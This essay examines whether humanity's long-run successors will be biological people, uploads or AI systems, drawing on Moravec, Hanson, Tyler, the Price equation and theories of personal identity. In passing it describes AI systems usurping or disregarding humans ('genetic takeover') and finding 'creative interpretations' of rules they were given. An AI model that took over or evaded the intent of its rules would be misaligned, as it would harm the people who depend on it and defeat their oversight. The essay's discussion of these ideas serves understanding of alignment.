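# Who will handle dangerous technology in the long run: descendants of living things or of AI systems, and what "descendants" should mean

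## The question, and the background needed to follow it

Many people believe that humanity's descendants will be more intelligent than people are now, and so will handle dangerous technology better. They mostly mention this belief in passing, as a reason not to worry or to leave a hard decision for later. The belief has several versions, some much more modest than others.

The economic version appears in Reason's *Do We Owe Future Generations Anything?*, an article on climate policy. Why should people who earn an average of $7,000 a year give up income for people who, on some projections for 2100, will earn over $107,000 in developed countries and over $66,000 in developing ones, and who will also have better technologies? This argument doesn't require future people to be cleverer. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a version based on knowledge in *Are we living at the hinge of history*.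 Suppose a person today has a 60% chance of using some resources well, a person in the future has an 80% chance, and success is worth 1 unit and failure 0. The expected values are 0.6 and 0.8, so the person today should pass the resources on, even at a loss of up to 0.2 units.

MacAskill's condition is that the later people must do better "by our own lights". A successor who nearly always succeeds at something the giver thinks worthless achieves nothing by that standard. Dangers also differ from resources, because money can be saved for wiser people, while a dangerous technology arrives when somebody builds it, whether or not those people exist yet.

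The philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) wrote in *On What Matters* that if people survive the dangerous period ahead, "our descendants or successors could end these risks" by settling other star systems across the galaxy. In an earlier volume, Parfit (2011) had named only "our descendants" as able to spread that far. Neither passage gives much reason to leave the problem to posterity, because the people living in the dangerous centuries have to survive them first.

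The claim that our descendants will be more intelligent is bolder, and whether it is true may depend on who the descendants are. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing about machines in *After Life* (1989) when he expected humanity's descendants to "design their yet smarter progeny". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky shared Moravec's hopes for machines, but he wrote about people with ordinary brains in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994): "There's no sign that we're getting smarter." Minsky asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Archimedes, or any recent playwright better than Euripides. This is weak evidence, because comparing geniuses tells us little about everyone else.

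So the everyday claim runs together four questions:

1. What counts as a descendant? A lot can hang on the word. Nicholas Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, defended the thesis that what matters most is the general path along which "our descendants develop".
2. Which lineage will be in control? Clever descendants are little help if somebody else makes the decisions.
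3. Will that lineage be more intelligent than people are now, and how soon? Dangerous technology may come first.
4. Does greater intelligence make such technology safer? It could also mean more inventions to be afraid of.

### The candidates

"Descendant" here has its broadest sense: a later thing that exists, and is as it is, partly because of an earlier thing. A lineage is a chain of ancestors and descendants along which traits pass. A great-grandchild is a descendant in this sense, and so is a computer program that learned from what people wrote. The candidates are:

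- Unmodified people, born as people are now, who differ from the present generation mainly in what they have learned and what tools they own.
- Genetically enhanced people, whose parents or doctors selected embryos or edited genes to raise mental ability or some other trait.
- Uploads, also called emulations: working copies of particular human brains, run on computers.
- AI systems, together with the later systems that they help to build or train.

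Unmodified and enhanced people belong to a biological lineage, which continues from present organisms by reproduction. AI systems form a machine lineage, a line of designed intelligences. Uploads fit neither description well, since they are not born and nobody designs their minds.

Moravec thought little of genetic enhancement. Enhanced people would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and would still think with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Moravec argued that once engineers could build minds from any material, a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". This argument is about the distant limits of each material and doesn't settle who gets ahead in the next fifty years.

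Moravec proposed uploading in answer to a more personal complaint, that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. In *After Life*, the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that imitates that layer. The surgeon compares the program's signals with those of the tissue and adjusts the program until they nearly match. The patient can then press a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer of cells and starts on the next. By the end the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, where it can think a thousand times faster. The program can also run on several machines at once.

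This is a thought experiment. Moravec made the steps gradual so that the patient's thinking is never interrupted, which is meant to make it plausible that the patient survives. A reader who doubts that can still call the upload a descendant, because its existence and its characteristics both come from the patient.

### Nanotechnology, superintelligence and alignment

Most manufacturing shapes material in bulk. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposal to build things by placing each atom where the designer wants it. The most ambitious version includes an assembler, a general-purpose machine that works at the atomic scale and can copy itself. Minsky supposed that one copy takes a week. If every machine keeps copying itself, the number doubles weekly, and after 30 weeks one machine has become 2³⁰, a little over a billion. Minsky imagined fields of solar-powered micro-factories that people would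 grow much as they now grow trees.

The same doubling makes the idea frightening, since a mistake or a weapon could multiply just as fast. Minsky advised care with all "things (such as ourselves) that might be able to reproduce themselves". Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, but the usual reason for taking the possibility seriously is that living cells already make molecular machinery and copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses organisms as a guide to what nano-scale engineering might achieve. It distinguishes "wet" machinery, which needs water as a cell does, from "dry" machinery that could work in the open air. Cells are good evidence that wet machinery is possible, but weaker evidence for dry machinery.

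Nanotechnology also affects who the descendants could be, because Minsky's method for replacing a brain relied on it. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, would copy a brain's trillion or so parts in about 17 minutes. In that scheme, people need the dangerous technology before they can become the superior beings who might manage it. Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) lists fields that give people more power "to both improve and damage the world". The list includes nanotechnology, along with two proposed ways of making people more intelligent, genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces. This overlap between dangerous technologies and ways of enhancing people is partly why the order of arrival matters to writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would have superintelligence come before advanced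 nanotechnology.

Superintelligence means an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, so a computer that excels only at chess is not a superintelligence. Hans Moravec (1994) pointed out in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that desk-sized computers could by then play chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person.

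The statistician I. J. Good described the full version in 1965, calling it an ultra-intelligent machine. The core of his argument, quoted in Daily Maverick (2020), is that such a machine would surpass people in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument shows that this loop would exist, but not how quickly the machines would improve. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or might have to wait for experiments and factories.

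The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected the change to happen very fast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he compared it with the rise of humans. Animals mostly solve new problems no faster than natural selection does, but humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals. He called this break the Singularity.

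Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. In 2007 the common word was "friendly". Reason (2007) reported that the chief goal of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Moravec's 1994 talk had already proposed building the law into the motives of future companies that run without human staff, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. These companies would not want to cheat, but they might still find "creative interpretations of the laws", so people would need to spend a period tuning the machines to follow the intended spirit. Much of the difficulty of alignment is in this last step, because a system can follow every rule its makers wrote down and still miss what they meant.

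### From "mind children" to the Good Ancestor workshop

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) did the most to popularize the idea that machines could be descendants. Moravec argued that humans inherit through both genes and culture, a growing stock of information that people keep in nervous systems, libraries and computers. So far culture has depended entirely on living humans. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover", in which the human race would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

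"Usurped" and "progeny" imply different relationships between people and machines, and Moravec never quite chose between them. In the 1994 talk, he said that humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or turned itself into something new, depending on one's point of view. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, kept in Elon University's collection of predictions, he reasoned that evolution had fitted people for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, and that people could now build "robot children" better suited to present conditions. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines "can be viewed as children of our minds" because they will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values. The first two reasons are about the machines' origins, but the third is a prediction that will come true only if somebody solves alignment.

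Minsky adopted the phrase "mind-children" and saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". The economist Robin Hanson went further in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), arguing that AI systems are literally our descendants. Moravec also welcomed machine children, but in a 1994 talk he called freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth". Under the arrangement he described, people could improve their own biology within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go beyond those limits would have to give up the vote, the legal standing of a human being and the right to live on Earth.

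The question of who our descendants would be came up in February 2007 at a workshop on the "Good Ancestor Principle". The Uplift Academy held the invitation-only workshop in Encinitas, California, on 4 and 5 February, according to *Good Ancestor Workshop*, a notice by one of the speakers, Mihai Nadin (2007). The principle was named after a question that Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, thought the most important one people could ask: "Are we being good ancestors?" *Good Ancestors... But Who Are Our Descendants?*, published a few days later, is a summary by one participant, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2007). It attaches few names to the views it reports, so it is better evidence of what people discussed than of how many agreed.

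According to Cascio, the discussion started from the assumption that descendants would be "people like us", with the same cycle of love, pain, family and death. On that assumption, a good ancestor attends to problems in the outside world, such as war, poverty and the environment. Some participants instead proposed genetically enhanced, very long-lived populations. That conversation stayed on how the enhanced might abuse everyone else and never reached what the present generation might owe them. Someone pointed out that people who live for centuries would in effect become their own descendants.

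The group then discussed the Singularity and kept returning to the question of what niche would remain for humans if machines surpassed them. Vinge, who was present, was not certain that a Singularity would happen. Ben Goertzel, who ran Novamente, a company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), was far more confident. He said that with the right funding Novamente could have a working system within ten years, and that the Singularity would follow fairly soon after. Cascio half-joked about having met the man who was going to destroy the world. Ten years later, in 2017, there was no working AGI system, though Goertzel's forecast had depended on the funding.

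Goertzel did not want that outcome. Cascio quotes a 2002 essay in which Goertzel hoped that future AGIs would not feel about humans as most humans feel about cows and sheep, and asked why a mind so far above ours should value us at all. Goertzel listed values that AGIs should hold, including diversity, life, the creation of new patterns, the preservation of existing structures, compassion, and the happiness and continued existence of humans. Choosing such values is hard because new patterns often replace existing structures, and an AGI could value diversity and life in general without keeping any humans. That is presumably why Goertzel listed humans separately.

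According to Cascio, the participants quickly recognised that AGI would mean "a parallel line of descendants". To answer Salk's question, they now had to consider how to be good ancestors to two sets of descendants, and part of the duty to one was to make sure that the other was "helpful, not harmful".

In the workshop paper *Anticipation as an attractor*, Nadin (2007) called Salk's question "rhetorical at best". Nadin argued that competition was already pushing work onto machines because they cost less than people, and that people who hand over their practical and creative work lose the sense of the future that makes them feel responsible as ancestors. Nadin also expected whoever comes next to choose differently, and perhaps to choose to regard the present generation as irrelevant. If Nadin is right, good intentions towards descendants have limited effect, because economic pressure decides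 much of what those descendants will be.

*Related topics*, on the website Milliongenerations, makes a different complaint, that worries about what descendants would be like overshadowed the workshop, although their nature matters much less than their existence. That is a fair point for someone who cares only that civilisation continues, but it does not help the everyday claim that descendants will be intelligent enough to be safe, because that claim is about their nature. Existence and nature are also hard to separate when there are two lines of descendants. If Goertzel's fear about the cows and sheep is sound, whether any human descendants exist depends partly on what the machine descendants are like.

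## Descent by copying and selection

The people at the Encinitas workshop readily accepted that AI systems would be a second line of descendants. Robin Hanson has tried to prove it using the theory of natural selection. This section therefore uses "descendant" in a narrower sense than before, to mean a later thing with traits copied from an earlier one, in a process where some traits leave more copies than others.

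Natural selection needs things that vary, pass on their differences, and differ in how many copies they leave, whether or not they use DNA. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson points out that Darwin knew nothing of DNA, whose role biologists worked out over the following century. Hanson thinks culture is another case of the same process, and calls cultural evolution "Darwinian, literally". Cultural inheritance passes on behaviour, knowledge and values through learning instead of DNA. A person has only two DNA parents but learns from many people, some of them the same age, and can pass on a new habit the day after picking it up. Hanson treats these as differences in speed and number.

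### From "genes" to AI systems

Hanson's Quillette essay redefines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and your descendants' behaviour. For billions of years those parts were mostly DNA, but for at least the last ten thousand years most human "genes" have been in culture. Hanson argues that engineers are giving AI systems human tendencies, including awe, laughter, love, markets, law and democracy, because they want systems that can share a world with people. When AI systems help to build better AI systems, they will tend to pass on the same tendencies. Hanson concludes that AI systems are your descendants, because whatever passes on your "genes" is your descendant.

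In Brin, Hanson and Godwin's *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), Hanson describes two attitudes toward other creatures that evolution has given us. We feel rivalry toward creatures that exist alongside us and compete for mates, allies or resources. If they win, the future has more of their genes and fewer of ours, so we evolved to be suspicious of them, especially when they are strange. We feel nurture toward future creatures that arise from us and share our genes. We evolved to indulge them even when they turn out very different, grow more powerful than we are and win their conflicts with us. Hanson puts advanced AI systems under nurture because they are still to come and will inherit many of our "genes", and he calls fighting them for being strange "a huge evolutionary mistake".

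Hanson compares this with an argument that nobody should leave Earth because people living in space would one day outnumber those on Earth and might kill them. Hanson agrees that taking a side might make sense once both groups exist. But today nobody lives permanently in space, and both future groups will descend from people now on Earth, who have no general reason to prefer one to the other.

Hanson adds in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do worse in space than other people's. If the analogy holds, the same exception should apply to AI. Almost nobody's children will be as well suited as AI systems to life as a computer program, so by Hanson's own rule, anyone who has or hopes to have children has some ground for hostility. Hanson could answer that AI systems are among everyone's personal descendants too, but whether they are is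 the point in dispute.

### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Critics told Hanson that AI systems could be descendants only by metaphor, because they have no DNA and do not belong to our species. Hanson replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that the word is a technical term in the general theory of selection. Selection favours "a tendency of things to cause similar future things with a similar tendency", and those similar future things are descendants. By this definition, if a thing lasts, its later self is a descendant, and if a person gets a friend to copy a habit, the friend is one too. The most important way to have descendants is to make new things with the same tendency.

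Hanson accepts some odd results of his definition. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants. They are poor ones, because they share very few features with you and friction soon stops them. Hanson compares them to mules, which are usually infertile. Avalanches and nuclear bombs make longer cascades, but these also end soon. A computer virus that copies itself is also a descendant of its author, though its line will probably die out. If the author lets the virus change its copies, the line may last longer, because some changed copies may survive when the original would not. A novel resembles its writer in some ways and may lead other authors to write similar books, so those authors and their books are descendants too. But novels need people to reproduce far more than people need novels.

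So being a descendant in this sense is cheap, and Hanson needs a further test to decide which descendants deserve help. The most deserving, he says, are those that:

- inherit more features from you
- most need your support
- do the least harm to your other descendants
- are likely to reproduce and spread widely in a broad range of situations.

Hanson thinks that advanced AI systems will probably be "extra worthy" by these criteria. The criteria conflict, though, since a descendant that can spread widely almost anywhere is unlikely to be the one that most needs support. And people who fear AI are worried precisely that it will harm our other descendants. Hanson argues here almost entirely from inherited features, saying that AI systems are taking in "pretty much everything about our culture that they are capable of inheriting". The phrase "that they are capable of inheriting" weakens this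 claim, which would still be true of a system that could inherit very little. Finding out how much present systems do inherit requires evidence beyond the definition.

Values are the hardest part. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Hanson too quickly infers that AI systems trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours. An AI accountant, for instance, would need to know what its clients find fair or funny, but it could know this without caring about fairness or jokes. Yudkowsky and Soares take a stronger position, which Hanson (2025) paraphrases in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* as the claim that knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Hanson objects that this claim would count against any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological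 ones. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who says that training tells us nothing, but it is weaker against a more modest worry, since biological descendants would at least start from a human brain and AI systems do not.

### Which lineage?

Tim Tyler, who blogs about memes, objects to the redefinition of "genes" itself. Memes are pieces of culture that spread by copying, such as tunes, recipes and beliefs. In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), Tyler argues that Hanson mixes up separate kinds of inheritance. Organisms such as humans are "menageries" of many independent lines of inheritance, and a generation means something different in each. A person carries DNA, memes and gut bacteria, which do not all go to the same places, so Tyler asks, "Descendants on which lineage?" AI systems will probably inherit from our memes, but they will not inherit from our DNA unless somebody takes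 considerable trouble to preserve the information in it.

Tyler adds that, by Hanson's classification, the gut bacteria a person excretes are that person's descendants, yet nobody feels obliged to indulge them. Hanson could reply that they rank with the pebbles, since they share few features with the person. That reply wouldn't affect Tyler's main point, which concerns people's objections to machines replacing humanity. Hanson attributes these objections to a misfired instinct, while Tyler sees "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage", which is not a mistake from the losing lineage's standpoint. The complaints come from people rather than genes, though, and people carry both DNA and memes and may care about either, both or neither.

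Tyler thinks this competition is already visible in falling birth rates. Time and money spent on babies can't go to learning and spreading memes. In small groups, people got many of their memes from relatives. Now they get most of them from strangers, and a meme that spreads this way can do well even if its carriers have no children. In the interview, Hanson also attributes low fertility to culture, but for a different reason. He says that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and those that adopted harmful habits soon disappeared. Now a few large cultures change quickly with little to correct them, so they drift. The two writers disagree about the cause, but both accept that the culture people inherit can work against their DNA. This is awkward for Hanson's argument, because an AI system could be a faithful heir of human culture and still be bad for human genes.

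Genetic evolution may eventually correct a conflict between culture and genes. *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, by El Mouden, André and colleagues, developed a formal framework for inheritance through culture, and the blogger Jason Collins applies it to such conflicts in *The interplay of genetic and cultural evolution*. Suppose that people admire and copy those who have few children, and that a mutation makes its carriers pay more attention to people with large families. The carriers will copy those people and have more children themselves, so the mutation will spread. Over a long enough time, culture and genes will favour the same behaviour again. The process is slow, and Collins notes that culture can change so much faster than genes that the two may conflict widely in the meantime.

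This remedy works because the carriers of culture have genes. People who ignore a harmful custom leave more children, so the custom loses carriers. An AI system has no human genes for selection to act on. If culture stopped depending on people, as in Moravec's "genetic takeover", it could move any distance from what helps human DNA replicate, and no mutation in people would bring it back.

One reader who commented on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* said that few evolutionary biologists would accept Hanson's use of "descendant", which in their field means biological offspring and the offspring of offspring. Another accepted Hanson's use of the word but asked why anyone should care, since many people care about having human descendants because of instinct and tradition, and neither leads them to care about AI systems. A third said that people rarely value descendants simply for being descendants.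 In this reader's view, people are attached to particular human beings, and to humanity because its members share traits such as a human kind of experience.

These objections apply to the part of Hanson's case that depends on the word "descendant" implying an attitude. Parents' reason for looking after a baby is not that it is a similar future thing with a similar tendency. If Hanson's definition covers both the baby and a pebble, the reason for tenderness must come from something the definition leaves out. Natural selection's "approval" also does not settle the separate question of whether descent gives anyone a moral reason to favour one future over another.

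### The Price equation

Hanson and Tyler could both be right about selection and still disagree about descendants. An equation published in 1970 by George Price, a former chemist on the Manhattan Project who had taken up evolutionary theory, makes it possible to see exactly where they differ. In one common form it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols mean the following:

- z is the amount of some trait that an ancestor has, and z̄ is the average among the ancestors.
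- Δz̄ is the change in that average between the ancestors and their descendants.
- w is an ancestor's fitness, meaning the number of descendants it has, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Δz is the average trait of an ancestor's descendants minus the trait of the ancestor.
- E means the average over all ancestors.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive if ancestors with more of the trait tend to have more descendants, and negative if they tend to have fewer.

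The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures altered copying, which biologists call transmission.

In a population of two ancestors, one has trait value z = 1 and leaves 1 descendant, which copies the trait imperfectly and has z = 0.8. The other has z = 0 and leaves 3 descendants, which copy the trait perfectly. The ancestors' average trait value is 0.5, and their average fitness is 2.

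For selection, the average of w times z is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0)/2 = 0.5. Subtracting 2 × 0.5 gives a covariance of −0.5, and dividing by the average fitness gives −0.25. For copying, the average of w times Δz is (1 × −0.2 + 3 × 0)/2 = −0.1, and dividing by 2 gives −0.05. The total change is −0.3, so the average should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging the four descendants directly gives the same answer, since one has 0.8 and three have 0, and 0.8/4 = 0.2.

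Most of the fall happened because the ancestor without the trait had more descendants. Copying contributed less because its loss of 0.2, though nearly as large as the selection effect, affected only one descendant in four. As Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the average change caused by copying.

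The Price equation does not predict anything. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it follows from the definitions of its terms, whatever the physical process, so it is true of any case to which it applies. Critics have likened it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know this. The equation is useful in the dispute about AI because it shows what someone must specify before the word "selection" means anything. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists four things: a population of ancestors, a population of descendants, the trait value of every member of each, and a map that links every descendant to an ancestor.

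### Choosing the map

The equation does not determine which map to use. For example, a writer might love puns (z = 1) and have no children, while a farmer dislikes them (z = 0) and has two children who dislike them too. Engineers train six AI systems on the writer's books, and all six come to love puns as much as the writer does. Copying is perfect in every case, so only selection can change the average z.

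| | DNA map | Cultural map |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's descendants | 0 | 6 AI systems |
| Farmer's descendants | 2 children | 2 children |
| Average fitness | 1 | 4 |
| Effect of selection | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Average love of puns | falls from 0.5 to 0 | rises from 0.5 to 0.75 |

Both columns cover the same events, and both calculations are correct. On the DNA map, humans have no AI descendants, and selection has wiped out the love of puns. On the cultural map, the writer has the largest family in the story. Hanson is using the cultural map when he says that AI systems are literally our descendants, and Tyler is asking him to say which map he is using.

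Scientists choose a map to suit the question. Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026), in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, simulated consumers who share a renewable resource and either restrain their harvesting or take all they can. The consumers have offspring and sometimes copy the traits of a heavier neighbour. The study counted both offspring and imitators as descendants, and counted a consumer who survived as one of its own descendants, much as Hanson does. This suits a study of which harvesting habits last, because an imitator carries on a habit as well as a child does. The paper also warns that definitions of cultural fitness conflict, and that others might measure it by wealth or by mass. By the same reasoning, a cultural map is suited to asking whether algebra or the love of puns will survive, but not whether there will be any people.

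The choice is even wider in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede 2023), which rewrites the equation so that links can be partial and almost any kind of link will do. It covers imitation, a single animal learning from rewards, and even evaporation. In a warm liquid, the fastest particles are the most likely to escape into the air, so particles with more energy contribute less to the energy of the liquid that remains. Borgstede calls this negative covariance between energy and fitness a genuine case of selection, which puts evaporation alongside Hanson's pebbles. Because the equation counts even particles in an evaporating liquid as ancestors and descendants, we can't use it alone to decide whom to treat as our children.

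The example of the writer is also too simple, because it gives each AI system a single cultural ancestor. A real system may learn from the writing of millions of people. Borgstede's version can in principle give each of them a small share, though Borgstede admits that cultural influence is often hard to measure. Daniel Nettle, who had helped to write the framework of El Mouden and colleagues, later raised a more basic objection. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020), he argues that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealization. Inheritance needs influence that runs one way, from ancestor to descendant, and it must be possible to say who influenced whom and by how much. If two colleagues send a theory back and forth until both have changed their minds, neither is the ancestor. A song that owes a little to nearly every earlier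 song has no identifiable parents. Nettle allows that the idealization may work for some things, such as the basic sounds of a native language, which children learn early and without debate.

This directly contradicts Hanson's claim to be speaking literally. It also makes it harder to say which people have AI descendants, or how many. AI systems could still inherit from us, since a great deal of influence can pass between people and machines without forming a neat family tree. People now also learn from what AI systems write, so the influence runs both ways.

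Nettle also gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would keep passing on the traits on Hanson's list. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable their songs were. In the first simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot small details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, learners still forgot details but preferred the singers with the most complicated songs. Songs became simpler by nearly the same amount in all three, even though selection favored complicated songs in the third.

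DNA is copied the same way whatever it encodes, so in biology the copying term is usually close to zero. People change culture as they copy it, often in a consistent direction. Nettle cites experiments in which each participant learns a story from the one before, and within a few tellings the story often bears little relation to the original. If each generation of AI systems passed on 95% of some human trait, about 36% would remain after 20 generations, even if every system had the same number of successors. A machine lineage can avoid this loss by copying a program exactly, but then the program doesn't improve. Hanson expects AI systems to build better ones, and each new design could lose some inherited traits.

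Nettle considers another way to save the idea of cultural inheritance, by treating the songs rather than the singers as ancestors and descendants. Later performances can't influence earlier ones, so the links run in one direction. But then people do not inherit culture. They are the environment in which songs compete, as a forest is for birds. If AI systems took over the singing, they would be a new habitat for the songs, which would have descendants there even if the people had none.

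## Other tests of descent: parentage, continuity of mind and shared values

Hanson's test, descent by copying and selection, is one way to narrow the broad sense of "descendant". People also trace descent through birth, the survival of a mind and shared values. Each test suits a different reason for caring who comes next, and the tests give different results for uploads and AI systems.

### Parentage

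By the parentage test, your descendants are your biological children, their children and so on, however little they resemble you. A daughter who rejects her parents' religion and politics is still their descendant.

The best reason for preferring this test may come from a reader of *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, who argued that human descendants will be like us in ways that AI systems won't, because AI systems think differently from us and their brains and bodies work differently. The reader concluded that AI systems "might as well be alien invaders". A child gets a human brain, body and infancy together, including features that nobody would have thought to list as worth keeping, while an AI system gets only what its designers and training material happen to supply.

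Hanson answers that AI systems will inherit our behaviour, and often similar bodies, without the DNA that encodes them in us, and that "DNA-encoding was a temporary choice". This is a good answer to someone who values DNA for its own sake. It addresses the reader's worry about how the successors think less well, because a robot with arms and legs could still have a very strange mind.

The parentage test sets no limit on change. An unbroken chain of births connects people to fish, and our descendants could end up just as unlike us. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (an essay on AI, genetic engineering and "brain-tampering") argues that the most neglected long-term goal is "simply making sure that humanity remains human". Parentage doesn't secure that goal, because generations of parents could edit their children's genes over a thousand years until nothing recognisably human was left,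 and every child would still pass the test.

### Continuity of mind

Philosophers developed the idea of mental continuity to explain what makes some future person you. It becomes a test of descent when the successor is an upload.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls a future being psychologically *connected* with you if its mental states are as they are largely because of your mental states now, through the right sort of cause. A memory is one such link, and so is a belief that lasts overnight. Psychological *continuity* is a chain of these links. In the encyclopedia's example, a student pays a library fine, becomes a lawyer who remembers paying it, and grows into an old woman who remembers the legal career but nothing of her student days. The old woman is still continuous with the student because a chain of memories links them through the lawyer.

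Parfit (1971) argued in *Personal identity* that identity over time is by nature a matter of degree, although we talk as if it must either hold or not. The links between parts of a life can be many or few, and Parfit (1973) compared this to the way relatives can be close or distant.

The main support for this view comes from a thought experiment about splitting a brain. Surgeons sometimes remove one hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose that they instead put your two hemispheres into two empty heads, and both recipients wake up with your memories and character. You can't be both of them, because they are two people and you are one. Many philosophers conclude that you are neither. That is odd, since you would have survived if only one of the transplants had succeeded. David Lewis proposed instead that two people had shared your body all along, as two roads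 can share a stretch before they fork. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival, because your relation to each recipient contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, yet it isn't identity.

This helps with descent, because a person can have many descendants but be identical to only one future person. It also favours uploads. Parfit thought that being destroyed and replaced by an exact replica was "about as good as ordinary survival", and anyone who agrees has little reason to rank an upload below their own older self.

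Philosophers called animalists disagree because they think people are organisms. On their view, moving your brain into another head would give somebody else a new brain and leave you with an empty skull. They add that nobody is psychologically continuous with a 12-week-old foetus, yet most people looking at an ultrasound picture think they see someone who will grow up.

Continuity of mind has a similar problem as a test of descent. Newborns remember nothing of their parents' lives, so if descent required strong mental continuity, almost no one in history would have had descendants. We could loosen the test to include the beliefs, habits and turns of phrase that children pick up at home, but then it would be hard to distinguish from cultural inheritance.

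Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough, does so more closely than anything else, and has properties that grow out of the earlier one's. Closeness is measured on a weighted scale. Cooper (2008) explains the theory in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* using the Ship of Theseus. The crew replace every plank at sea, while somebody collects the old planks and rebuilds the ship on shore. The ship at sea scores 1 for continuous structure and 0 for material, and the ship on shore scores the reverse. With equal weights, the ships tie at 0.5 and neither is the original. If structure has a weight of 0.6, the ship at sea is the closer continuer, by 0.6 to 0.4.

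Nozick thought that people, unlike ships, partly choose how much each kind of continuity counts towards their identity. So an upload might continue someone who cares mostly about memories, but not someone who cares a lot about having a human body. When two continuers tie, Nozick suggested viewing them through "Platonic glasses", as the nearest thing to survival the world offers. Parfit called this theoretically irrational, though perhaps practically rational as a comfort. Cooper defends Nozick using Nozick's own later theory of rational belief, which gives weight to what a belief symbolises. This defence mostly shows that the belief may be worth having, which Parfit had already granted.

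On Nozick's theory, whether an upload is you can depend on whether someone is running a second copy elsewhere. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors, 2004) defends this reliance on external facts as a way around a problem that theories limited to internal facts can't solve. Applying the theory to humanity as a whole has a strange result. AI systems would not be humanity's closest continuer while there were people, but they might become so if people died out, even if the systems themselves didn't change. Competition between candidates makes less sense for descent than for a throne, which only one heir can have, because a second child doesn't make the first any less a descendant.

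### Shared and endorsed values

By the values test, successors are your descendants if they care about what you care about. A looser version asks only that you would endorse what they care about once you understood it. Many people want descendants largely so that the things they think worth doing will go on, which neither DNA nor memory guarantees. The test also fits MacAskill's condition that it makes sense to leave things to later people only if they will do better "by our own lights".

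It is hard to say which changes in values are acceptable. In a dialogue in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja would accept a change in which foods she enjoys, but would not want to lose the underlying value of having food she likes. When the other speaker, Robin, asks for a worrying example, Katja suggests AI systems that "just want to make profit". Robin answers that people already want to make profit. But people who want profit nearly always want other things too, and Katja seems to be worried about systems that want nothing else.

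Hanson doubts that the problem is specific to machines. In a 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, he wrote that such concerns "depend little on how artificial will be our descendants". It is fair to ask that we apply the values test to humans and machines alike, and if we do, many grandchildren will fail it. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson writes that if you put your values ahead of reproduction, tendencies like yours will become "a declining fraction of future behavior". This doesn't make the values wrong, but successors chosen for their values may not be the ones who last.

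A gradual version of the test requires only that each generation approve of the next. An Econlib post expresses the attitude behind it. Its writer says that economic growth since 1900 has cut people off from the past and improved the world beyond anything his great-grandparents could have imagined. He hopes they would have been happy for him, and he is already happy for his "super-descendents". The gradual version is less demanding, since we would only have to judge successors we can meet.

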